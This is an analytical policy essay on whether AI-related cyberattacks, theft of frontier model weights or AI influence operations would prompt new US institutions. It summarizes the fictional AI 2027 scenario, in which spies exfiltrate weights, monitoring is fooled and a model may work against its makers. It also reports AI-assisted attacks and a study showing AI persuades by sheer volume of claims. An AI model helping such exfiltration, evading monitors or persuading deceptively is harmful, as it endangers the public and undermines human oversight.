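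Much of the response to Salt Typhoon did not last. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden had ordered after SolarWinds, was investigating the intrusions when the new administration dismissed its members in January 2025. That same month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks. It withdrew the ruling that November, a week after Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002. The $3 billion is more plausibly a lasting effect. The programme that received it had a shortfall of about that size for more than two years, and Congress supplied the money within months of the first reports. This fits the pattern of a stalled proposal passing after an event, although the money went to an existing programme.

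### Why espionage led to orders and boards

This is partly because governments regard spying as normal, since they do it themselves. After China stole the personnel records of about 22 million people from the American government, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said in 2015 that people had to "salute" the Chinese for it. A government that thinks this way is more likely to expel diplomats and repair its networks than to rebuild its institutions. Espionage also doesn't stop any service the public uses, and its extent becomes clear over months, often in secret briefings.

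The Colonial Pipeline attack tests this explanation, because drivers could see the empty petrol stations. The response was somewhat stronger, but even this visible disruption did not lead to a new department. The Transportation Security Administration, which is responsible for pipeline security, imposed binding rules within weeks. The law of March 2022 required companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

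The existence of these agencies probably matters more than the difference between spying and sabotage. In 2001 airlines and their contractors ran the checkpoints at American airports, so Congress had an obvious gap to fill. By 2021 the United States already had CISA, Cyber Command and the FBI's cyber division, and it was easier to give them another duty than to replace them. But the Colonial Pipeline attack killed nobody, so we can't tell from it what Congress would do after a cyberattack that killed people. People might then think the existing agencies had failed, as many thought the CIA and FBI had after 9/11.

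### Destructive attacks in 2026

In October 2026 hackers damaged refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) cites the French broadcaster BFMTV, which put the number of stores hit at roughly 300 in the Intermarché and Netto chains and under 100 in the Coopérative U chain. Temperatures in some units rose to 50°C, food spoiled, and some stores reported fires.

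France took about a month to blame Iran. *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the authorities tied the attack to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and requested international arrest warrants. France also summoned the Iranian ambassador and said it would seek European sanctions, according to *France Blames Iran for a Cyberattack That Heated Supermarket Refrigerators* (SecurityWeek, 2026). Iran denied involvement.

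AI hardly figured in the attack or the response to it. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* stated soon after the attack that there was no confirmed evidence of AI involvement. French intelligence later cited evidence that included Persian-language traces and links to a known group, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*. France's cyber agency handled the damage, while prosecutors and diplomats dealt with Iran. In Britain, the cyber arm of the intelligence services worked to secure tens of thousands of refrigerators and freezers, according to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, a Romanian summary of a *Financial Times* article.

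Where investigators did find AI, the known harm was smaller:

- In January attackers used Claude against a Mexican water utility but failed to reach its operational controls, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.
- In November Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers. The targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education, as UA.News' *Google says likely first fully automated AI attack* reports.
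- ABC News' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026) carries a claim by an official in Brussels that the attackers used AI-powered software.

American agencies responded at the first level, with warnings. According to Snyder, five agencies warned in August that attackers were using AI-generated code against industrial controllers. In November, an FBI advisory described intrusions with an AI-driven tool called ARTEX in many sectors, including energy and health care. Human Events' *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack* quotes the advisory.

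As of early December 2026, investigators had not publicly confirmed that AI played an important part in any destructive attack. The Hugging Face breach in July does not qualify, because no person directed the AI agents to attack. Attacks on water systems in Minnesota and Michigan that summer might still qualify, but nobody had publicly confirmed AI's role in them.

### Whether AI would get the blame

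After an attack, officials have to restore the service and find the attacker. They can do both without knowing whether the attacker used AI, and the French case suggests that they often will. Cyber agencies, or health agencies after an epidemic, would then get more money and powers, and nothing would change for AI. If the attack were bad enough, Congress might still create a new cyber department within two years. This would count as a rapid reorganization triggered by an AI event, even if nobody involved thought of it that way.

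Officials can also make the opposite mistake and suspect AI in an ordinary failure. In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence, though he himself was 98% certain they were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a capacity problem, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. AI may have contributed indirectly. Models such as Claude Mythos Preview find software flaws quickly, and American officials linked some outages to the rush of updates to fix them, according to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, another Romanian summary of the *Financial Times* article.

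Mullin's remark suggests that a politician might blame AI without proof. But the claim that AI was responsible would need to hold up for more than a few days for Congress to pass a law based on it.

### What would establish AI's role

Showing that attackers used AI is easier than showing that AI changed the outcome. A developer's records can establish use, as they did for GTG-1002. Anthropic argued that the pace, several operations a second, proved that a machine was doing the work. Victims' systems can also hold evidence. Otto (2026) writes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the automated tools leave noisy forensic traces. Seized computers or intercepted messages could settle the matter.

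A developer's records cover only its own models, so Anthropic can see only how people use Claude. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately leaves no such records. A careful attacker could also split the work between several companies' models so that no company saw the whole plan.

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes rules that would make the records more useful. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose a serious threat. Any event that weakened a claim in it would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could examine the model to find the cause. Officials could then have evidence of AI's role while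 they were still deciding how to respond, but only if the developer noticed the misuse.

Showing that AI made the difference requires comparing the attack with what the same people could have done without it. The strongest evidence would probably be a group with little skill doing something that only governments had managed before. Trials could also help, if teams of similar ability attempted the same task on a test network with and without AI. The group that France blames had already broken into industrial systems in several American states in 2023 and 2024, before capable AI agents were available. Even if investigators found that AI was used in the supermarket attack, a sceptic could reasonably say the group did not need it.

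Overall incident counts are also inconclusive. Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, counted about 1,500 cyber-extortion incidents in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, according to Adevărul. If that growth of about 36% a year had continued, there would be roughly 9,700 in 2026. The company counted some 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of 10,000 a year, which is only about 3% above the earlier trend. None of the incidents it analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI. This is weak evidence that AI has made little difference so far, because AI may have contributed to the trend in its later years and extortion is not the same as sabotage.

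### Scores for the three forms

The table assumes an attack serious enough to kill people or to interrupt an essential service for days.

| Feature | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Biological attack | AI-dependent military strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Visible | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Foreign adversary blamed | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Measurable gap | No | No | Partly |
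| Public fear | Partly, or yes if people die | Yes | Yes |

The biological attack scores "partly" on the first two features because cases would accumulate over days or weeks and might look natural. Blame is uncertain for both the biological attack and the cyberattack, since the culprits could be criminals or remain unknown. The military strike scores highest, including "partly" for a gap if a rival's weapons clearly beat American defences, but its use of AI would also be the easiest to treat as just another part of a weapon.

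A deadly cyberattack that the government blamed on a foreign state seems the most likely of the three to lead to a new civilian security body. That body would probably deal with AI, rather than cyber defence in general, only if evidence of AI's role came out within weeks, before Congress settled on a different remedy.

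## The view that theft of an American model would do it

If a foreign intelligence service copied an American frontier model, the theft would probably hurt nobody at first. But it would show that the company could not protect its model. No agency clearly has the job of guarding AI laboratories, so the government might have to give that job to somebody.

### What a thief gets

Training a frontier model takes computing power, data and research, and the weights are the product of all three. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that expense. To use them, a thief needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the weights might reveal, and computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per 750 words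 or so. The thief can also remove the safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, calls safeguards "effectively meaningless" once people can download a model's weights, and the same would apply to stolen weights.

Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief the data centres needed to run many copies, the staff who know how to improve the model, or the successor its developer is already training.

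Distillation and the theft of trade secrets are often confused with weight theft. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts x to a stronger model, collects its answers y, and adjusts its own model's weights θ to make those answers more probable, typically by minimizing −Σ log p(y | x, θ). The developer never sees the stronger model's weights, and its own model learns only what the answers reveal. Trade secrets are know-how, such as a better training method or the design of a data centre. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that such knowledge is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can leak some of it.

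| | Theft of weights | Distillation | Theft of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the taker gets | The complete model | An imitation of some of its skills | Methods for building models or the machines that train them |
| Usual method | Copying terabytes from guarded servers | Buying access, often through false accounts | Copying files, or bribing or hiring employees |
| What the taker still needs | Computers to run the model | Computers and staff to train a model, then run it | Computers, data and staff to train a model, then run it |

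### The theft in *AI 2027*

The most detailed case for theft as a trigger is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), in which a leading American company, OpenBrain, competes with a Chinese company, DeepCent. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials an unreleased model, Agent-2. A staffer drafts options for the president that go as far as nationalizing OpenBrain, but advisers talk the president out of major action, and he only adds security requirements to the company's defence contract.

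These come too late. Chinese spies use an insider's credentials to take over about 25 servers, and each server sends out roughly 4% of the model, or about 100 gigabytes. At just under a gigabyte a second, each piece takes a couple of minutes to transfer. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's traffic detects an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The government adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team, and the president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. By May, anyone working on the company's models has two months to get a security clearance.

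This is a fairly plausible account of how theft could draw a government into a company. A theft would discredit the advisers who had wanted to leave the company alone and give officials a limited, practical reason to intervene, which is to prevent another theft. The officials might then find other reasons to stay.

Even so, the theft in *AI 2027* does not cause a rapid reorganization. The officials work inside a private company under a contract that a later president could change, so this is closest to a second-level response. A joint Oversight Committee of company and government representatives, also based on a contract, forms eight months after the theft, when a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that a later model may be working against its makers.

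The theft may not be the main reason for the government's interest. Before it happens, the Pentagon already considers Agent-2's hacking skills a critical advantage, and AI has risen from fifth to second among the administration's priorities. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, expects "intense pressure for government to step in" if AI masters cyberwarfare, an explanation that doesn't depend on theft.

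The theft does not put China ahead either. By August DeepCent has adapted Agent-2 and is using it for research, but it still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks computing power. A thief that started level with the leader and progressed at half its pace would fall behind by one month of the leader's progress every two months. After fourteen months it would be seven months behind, which is the recent average lag for Chinese models. Fourteen months is long enough to matter in a crisis, but a rival would have to repeat the theft to stay level.

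### How well laboratories guard their weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the company of one of the study's co-authors. RAND then defined five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker a company could withstand.

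| Level | Attacker | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| 3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million | Months |
| 4 | Routine operations by state-backed hackers | Up to $10 million | A year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Years |

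Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, makes the standard more exact by requiring a company to have a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal its weights within two months. As an outsider, he estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 in December 2024 and that Google might be at level 3. He expects the move from level 3 to level 5 to take about a year even as a top government priority, and most of the security professionals he polled thought companies would need government help to get there. This is probably the best reason to think that a theft would change institutions, since a company that had lost its weights to a top state operation could not simply promise to do better.

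It is hard to say how much security has improved by 2026. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its policy aimed to protect against criminals, most insiders and untargeted state hacking, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that the laboratories' security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a first version of the requirements for level 5, but it is not evidence that any laboratory meets them.

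At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to five AI companies asking for data on their defences and on every known attempt to gain illegal access to their model weights. He warned that one theft by China could wipe out the American lead, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French version of a Reuters story.

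### From a theft to a new institution

A theft can trigger a reorganization only if someone notices it. The thief takes a copy, and SecurityWeek warned in 2024 that skilled attackers could leave the original file untouched and its owner unaware. *AI 2027* is not quite consistent about detection. In its story an AI monitor catches the transfer, but a technical note supposes that the attackers have fooled or disabled live monitoring. The size of the files helps defenders. Dean estimates that a model's weights take up about 2 terabytes, while a month's most valuable research secrets take up 1 kilobyte. He describes the weights as around a million times larger, but his figures give a ratio of about two billion. He expects Washington to learn of a theft of weights within a month.

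The company and the government must then decide whether to tell anyone. The company would fear losing customers and contracts. Intelligence agencies might want secrecy so they could watch what the thief did next or protect the source that told them. OpenAI kept quiet about a smaller breach. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology, though not its models. Executives told the staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

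Attributing the theft might be easy for the government but hard for anyone outside it. If a Chinese company released a model that behaved much like the stolen one, distillation would explain the resemblance almost as well as theft. Comparing the two models' weights could settle the question, but only if the Chinese company published its weights.

Finally, the president must want more than a quiet repair. He could put officials into a company at once, with its consent. A permanent body with its own powers would normally need Congress, and members would want evidence they could discuss in public. If each of these four steps had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had, one theft in sixteen would lead to all four. The true odds could be much higher or lower, but a theft has more ways to fail as a trigger than an attack everyone can see.

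### What known cases have changed

No government or laboratory appears to have publicly confirmed, by early December 2026, that a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights. The known losses are leaks. RAND counts one certain case and one arguable case in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the most capable models of its time. It cites reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. After the Meta leak, two American senators sent the company a letter of questions. In July 2023 Meta itself published the weights of the model's successor, which suggests that it didn't regard the leak as a disaster.

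The best-known prosecution is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who began copying confidential files on the company's AI chips and data-centre software in May 2022, while developing ties to Chinese technology companies. Google did not discover the extent of the copying until around the end of 2023. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The case relied on existing law and on a joint strike force that the Justice and Commerce departments had set up a year before he was charged. It does not seem to have led to any new security body. According to National Law Review, the Justice Department's AI task force of November 2026 has a much broader purpose.

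Accusations of distillation have had more political effect. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was banning accounts it suspected of distillation, and in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of it, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models through millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also claimed that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

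Some details of the advisory look wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3.

China denied the accusations and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). American companies also train on one another's output, which makes it harder to present distillation as a uniquely Chinese crime. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output.

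The agencies mostly asked American companies to defend themselves by detecting suspicious accounts, subtly altering the answers those accounts receive and sharing intelligence. Companies could also switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) explains. Two months later, a report from two Republican committee chairmen (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models and recommended penalizing those responsible. But their seven-month investigation was mainly about American companies' use of Chinese models, and Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* leads with the proposal to keep those models out of federal systems and high-risk infrastructure. The advisory and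 the congressional report are both first-level responses.

### Atomic espionage

The Soviet theft of American atomic secrets contributed to a national shock, but only years later. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. The test proved that Moscow had a bomb, but not that it had stolen the design. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, British police arrested him in February, and the FBI arrested Julius Rosenberg, a member of another spy ring, that July.

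The effects of the spies and the Soviet bomb are hard to separate. Truman announced work on a hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, days before the public heard of Fuchs, so the Soviet test probably mattered more to that decision. The spies are a more plausible cause of the Internal Security Act, which Congress passed over Truman's veto in September 1950. The act created a Subversive Activities Control Board to identify Communist organizations and make them register, though the board did nothing to protect laboratories. A similar bill had died in the Senate in 1948, and an earlier deadlock like that makes a trigger easier to recognize. But the Korean War had begun in June, and fear of Communists predated both the war and the spy cases.

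In February 1946, while the Senate was working on the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission, news broke that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic information. The scandal helped the senators who wanted stricter secrecy rules, but even without it, some civilian or military body would have had to take charge of the bomb after the war.

For AI, the equivalent of the 1949 Soviet test would be a Chinese system with an alarming ability that experts could trace to the stolen model, and the equivalent of Fuchs's arrest would be the arrest of an insider. Dean assumes that 0.5%, or five, of the thousand most important employees at a leading American laboratory are compromised, roughly the rate he gives for the Manhattan Project. If the laboratory limited access to 200 people, the chance of at least one spy among them would still be about 63%, treating each case as independent, so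 there may well be an insider to arrest. But Fuchs was arrested five months after the Soviet test, and a stolen AI model could be out of date in that time.

### Whether a silent theft can be a trigger

An undetected theft cannot trigger anything until its results appear. If only officials know about a theft, they may still be able to act, because governments can create institutions in secret. Truman set up the National Security Agency through a classified memorandum in October 1952. The background included espionage by William Weisband, a linguist who worked with American codebreakers. He had told Moscow that they could read Soviet messages, and the Soviet Union changed its codes in 1948. The government never tried him for spying, partly because a trial would have exposed the codebreaking.

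This is weak evidence that a secret theft would trigger a reorganization. The agency was created four years after the codes changed, and the review that led to it was mostly about rivalry among the military's codebreakers and their poor performance in Korea. The agency was also easier to hide, since its staff already worked for the military. AI laboratories employ thousands of civilians, many of them foreign citizens. In *AI 2027*, some of these people lose their access or their jobs when the government demands clearances. In reality, they would probably talk to reporters, and the theft would soon become public.

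### How theft scores

To the public, a theft that stays secret has none of the five features. A disclosed theft would count as sudden, because the news would break in a day even if the spies had left months earlier. It would be only partly visible, since people would have to trust officials about what the thief had taken. A foreign adversary would probably get the blame. The measurable gap would score "partly", as it did for the Soviet test, because the theft would only shrink or close an American lead. Public fear would score "partly" at best unless officials could point to a weapon that the stolen model made possible.

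Theft scores the same as a Chinese lead in AI, but it has a more obvious remedy, which is for the government to take over some of the laboratories' security. The government could do much of that through contracts and orders. A permanent body seems likely only if a spy were arrested or an alarming Chinese demonstration followed while the theft was still in the news.

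## Election interference in 2016 as a precedent for AI influence operations

In an influence operation, a foreign government tries to change what people in another country believe or how they vote, usually while hiding its role. AI could make such operations cheaper and more persuasive. The best reason to think an operation against an election would lead to new institutions is that it would harm the politicians who write the laws. After Russia interfered in the 2016 election without AI, the US government created or strengthened several bodies to deal with the problem, but much of this took years, and the second Trump administration undid a good deal of it in 2025.

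### What Russia did and when Washington said so

Russian military intelligence broke into the network of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the Democratic Party's national governing body, and into party officials' email accounts. It used invented identities to publish what it stole, and passed material to the website WikiLeaks. Meanwhile, the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media. Russian intelligence also got into parts of several state or local election boards, though not the kinds of systems that count votes, according to *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American spy agencies.

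The public learned of the interference in stages. The Washington Post reported the DNC break-in on 14 June 2016. Most of the officials who later spoke to Senate investigators had first heard of it from the news and took it for ordinary espionage, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. On 7 October, 32 days before the vote, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and ODNI said they were "confident" that the Russian government had directed the email thefts, but they did not yet attribute the probing of state election systems to it (DHS and ODNI, 2016). The scale of the social media campaign became public only in autumn 2017, when Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people might have seen the posts.

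President Obama waited until 29 December 2016 to expel 35 Russian officials and impose sanctions. The Senate committee found that his administration had held back before the election partly because a stronger public warning might have looked like help for Hillary Clinton and might itself have reduced confidence in the vote. A government responding to a bombing would not have these concerns.

### The institutions that followed

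The table counts from the public attribution of 7 October 2016.

| Change | Date | Time since attribution | Basis | What happened to it by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The State Department's Global Engagement Center gained the job of countering propaganda by foreign states | 23 December 2016 | 11 weeks | Law with an expiry date | Lapsed in December 2024; Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025 |
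| DHS named election systems critical infrastructure | 6 January 2017 | 3 months | Decision by the DHS secretary | The help for election offices that came with it shrank |
| The FBI formed its Foreign Influence Task Force | Autumn 2017 | About 1 year | Decision by the FBI director | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it on 5 February 2025 |
| Cyber Command began to act against foreign hackers before they struck | 2018 | Under 2 years | Presidential order and law | Kept its role |
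| Congress created CISA | 16 November 2018 | 25 months | Law | Survived, but paused its election work |
| The Foreign Malign Influence Center opened within ODNI | September 2022 | Almost 6 years | Law of December 2019 | Director Tulsi Gabbard announced in August 2025 that other offices would absorb its main functions |

The critical infrastructure designation came quickly but gave the federal government little power. In his *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure*, Johnson (2017) promised priority help with cybersecurity, but only to state and local officials who asked for it. He acknowledged that many state and local officials opposed the designation. Three days later, the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS, 2017) called it "legally and historically unprecedented."

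Cyber Command changed more substantially. It had mostly prepared to respond to attacks, but in 2018 it adopted a doctrine of operating continuously inside adversaries' networks. A law enacted that August confirmed that such secret operations count as ordinary military activity. American officials later told reporters that the command had cut off the Internet Research Agency's internet access on the day of the 2018 midterm elections.

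CISA is the only candidate for a rapid reorganization, and it misses the two-year standard by a month. It would meet the standard if the count started from the intelligence agencies' assessment of January 2017. Russian interference may have sped up CISA's creation, but it probably did not cause it. CISA grew out of an existing DHS directorate that officials had for some time wanted to make a full agency, and a House committee approved a bill to do so in June 2016, days before the public heard of the DNC hack.

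### What the government undid in 2025

The reversal began within weeks of President Trump's second inauguration. Bondi disbanded the FBI task force in a memo, citing more pressing priorities and the risk that prosecutors would abuse their discretion. CISA put on leave more than a dozen employees who worked on elections, paused its election-security work for an internal review, and stopped funding a network election offices used to share warnings.

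Rubio's part in this shows that the disagreement was also about how to respond to Russian interference, not only whether it had happened. As a senator, he accepted that it had, and in a joint statement on the Senate committee's findings, he, Cotton and other Republicans called the Obama administration "paralyzed" in recognizing the threat and "incompetent" in responding to it. As secretary of state, he closed the counter-disinformation office because, he said, it had spent taxpayers' money on silencing Americans. These positions are consistent if one thinks the interference was real but the remedy was worse.

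The legal basis of each body helps explain how easily its work was ended. The FBI task force existed by decision of the bureau's director, so a memo was enough to end it. Congress had created CISA by law, which protected the agency's existence but not its staff's election work, because the executive branch largely decides how to use an agency's people. A fourth-level response is therefore less permanent than it sounds.

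By autumn 2026, officials had fewer ways to warn one another. CNN interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts and concluded that the channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016 (quoted in Political Wire, *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026). Sources gave DiMolfetta a similar account and added that AI had lowered the cost of deceptive messages (*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, 2026).

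### Why naming Russia was not enough

The government blamed Russia within months, but the response was slow, scattered and easy to reverse, probably because the two parties disagreed about whether the country had been harmed. ODNI explicitly declined to judge whether Russia had affected the result. About 78,000 votes in three states had decided the presidency, so Democrats could believe that Russia had changed the outcome, and nobody could prove or disprove it. For Republicans, treating the interference as a national disaster came close to saying that their president had not won.

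This problem would affect almost any operation against an election. If the operation succeeds, the politicians it helped take office and have little reason to investigate it. If it fails, there is not much harm to respond to. Having politicians among the victims may not lead to quick action, because other politicians would have benefited.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. In July 2017 Congress passed new sanctions on Russia over the president's objections, by 419 votes to 3 in the House and 98 to 2 in the Senate, and the CISA bill met almost no opposition. The parties could evidently agree to punish Moscow and to protect computers, but they could not agree on offices that dealt with what Americans read and say, and those offices suffered most in 2025. CISA's help with election computers suffered too, but the agency's work on false claims about voting had made many Republicans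 suspicious of its whole election programme.

Another possible explanation, state control of elections, accounts for the limits on Johnson's decision, since the states would have resisted a federal role whichever party had won. But it doesn't account for the reversals of 2025, which also reached offices that had no dealings with the states. Cyber Command, which works against foreigners abroad, even gained a larger role. UA.News' *US elections 2026* (2026), which summarizes a Fox News report, says that in September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered all of military intelligence to treat election security as a top priority.

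The 2016 case suggests that agreement about who was responsible can be enough for sanctions and military operations, but that a lasting domestic institution also needs agreement that the event did harm and that the remedy is legitimate.

### How persuasive AI is

AI might change this if it made influence operations so effective that nobody could dispute the harm. The best evidence on its persuasiveness comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University first released in June 2026. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

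Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points more than the control chat did. The AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, where people could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity, professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

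The AI models seem to have won by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, responded with almost no delay, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, which could give an advantage to anyone willing to lie.

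These results are less alarming for covert operations because an AI posing as an American would give itself away if it answered instantly with 300 words. To pass it off as a person, an operator would have to give up most of the AI's advantage. Even then, it would be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and a government could run thousands of copies.

The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If AI's effect shrank by the same proportion every month, it would have been nearly 11 points after one month, a loss of about 17%. Persuasion probably fades faster at first, so the true figure may be much lower, but an operation in the last weeks of a campaign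 would not need lasting effects.

Reach is a bigger obstacle. Suppose an operation talks to a share r of voters, and a net share s of those switch from one candidate to the other. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 2rs. If s is 2%, overturning a one-point lead means reaching a quarter of the electorate, which is 1.25 million conversations in a state with five million voters. Real voters can also leave the conversation, and they would not be paid to take part as the people in the study were.

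### Romania's annulled election

Romania is the clearest case of a government treating an online campaign as a national emergency. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence documents that described coordinated accounts and paid influencers on TikTok. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election, although Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round.

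The court's reasons for the annulment included the opaque use of AI in the campaign. But the declassified documents mostly described accounts and influencers, which do not require AI, and suggested Russian involvement without proving it. Romanian journalists reported that a mainstream party had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance attacked the annulment as based on flimsy suspicions.

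Romania acted twelve days after the vote, far faster than the United States had, because a court could void the election without waiting for the parties to agree. The ruling changed who could become president but did not create a security body or move powers between existing ones. It also did not settle the dispute about harm, since Georgescu's supporters thought the court was the one interfering.

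### The American midterms of 2026

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a favourable test for AI influence operations, because the tools were much better than in 2016 and American defences were weaker. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) quotes Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee turned critic, who thought an operation of a quality "impossible in 2016" had become very cheap.

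According to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), two senior Democrats described a classified report that Russia was using AI to spread disinformation about candidates. A Russian network had already posted fake videos of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher telling people not to vote for Democrats. Some clips gained up to 200,000 views in an hour and then none, with hardly any likes, which suggests that most of the views came from bots.

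Another video accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual assault, and one post of it drew more than 1.3 million views. A similar video targeted Senate candidate Sherrod Brown in Ohio. CISA had publicly identified such fakes in earlier elections, but it did not respond when the Associated Press asked about these, Swenson (2026) reports in *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people*. Outside researchers, rather than CISA, traced the videos to Russia.

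Fake accounts were common, but few people saw what they posted. The monitoring company Cyabra studied about 274,000 posts on six races and judged roughly one in nine inauthentic. Real users still accounted for 99.8% of views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), a summary of a New York Times article. Cyabra did not establish who ran the accounts or whether they changed any votes.

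Voting went ahead without widespread disruption, according to NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026), and Talarico won. The Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that foreign efforts appeared minimal overall, but it also quotes experts who warn that some operations may still be undiscovered. That warning is reasonable, since the full story of the 2016 interference took a long time to emerge.

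Americans themselves made far more use of AI. CNA cites a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, of close to 300 AI-generated advertisements, mostly from Republican sponsors and backed by more than $187 million. One showed Talarico defacing a Bible. If AI does swing an American election, it may well be a domestic campaign using it legally rather than a foreign adversary.

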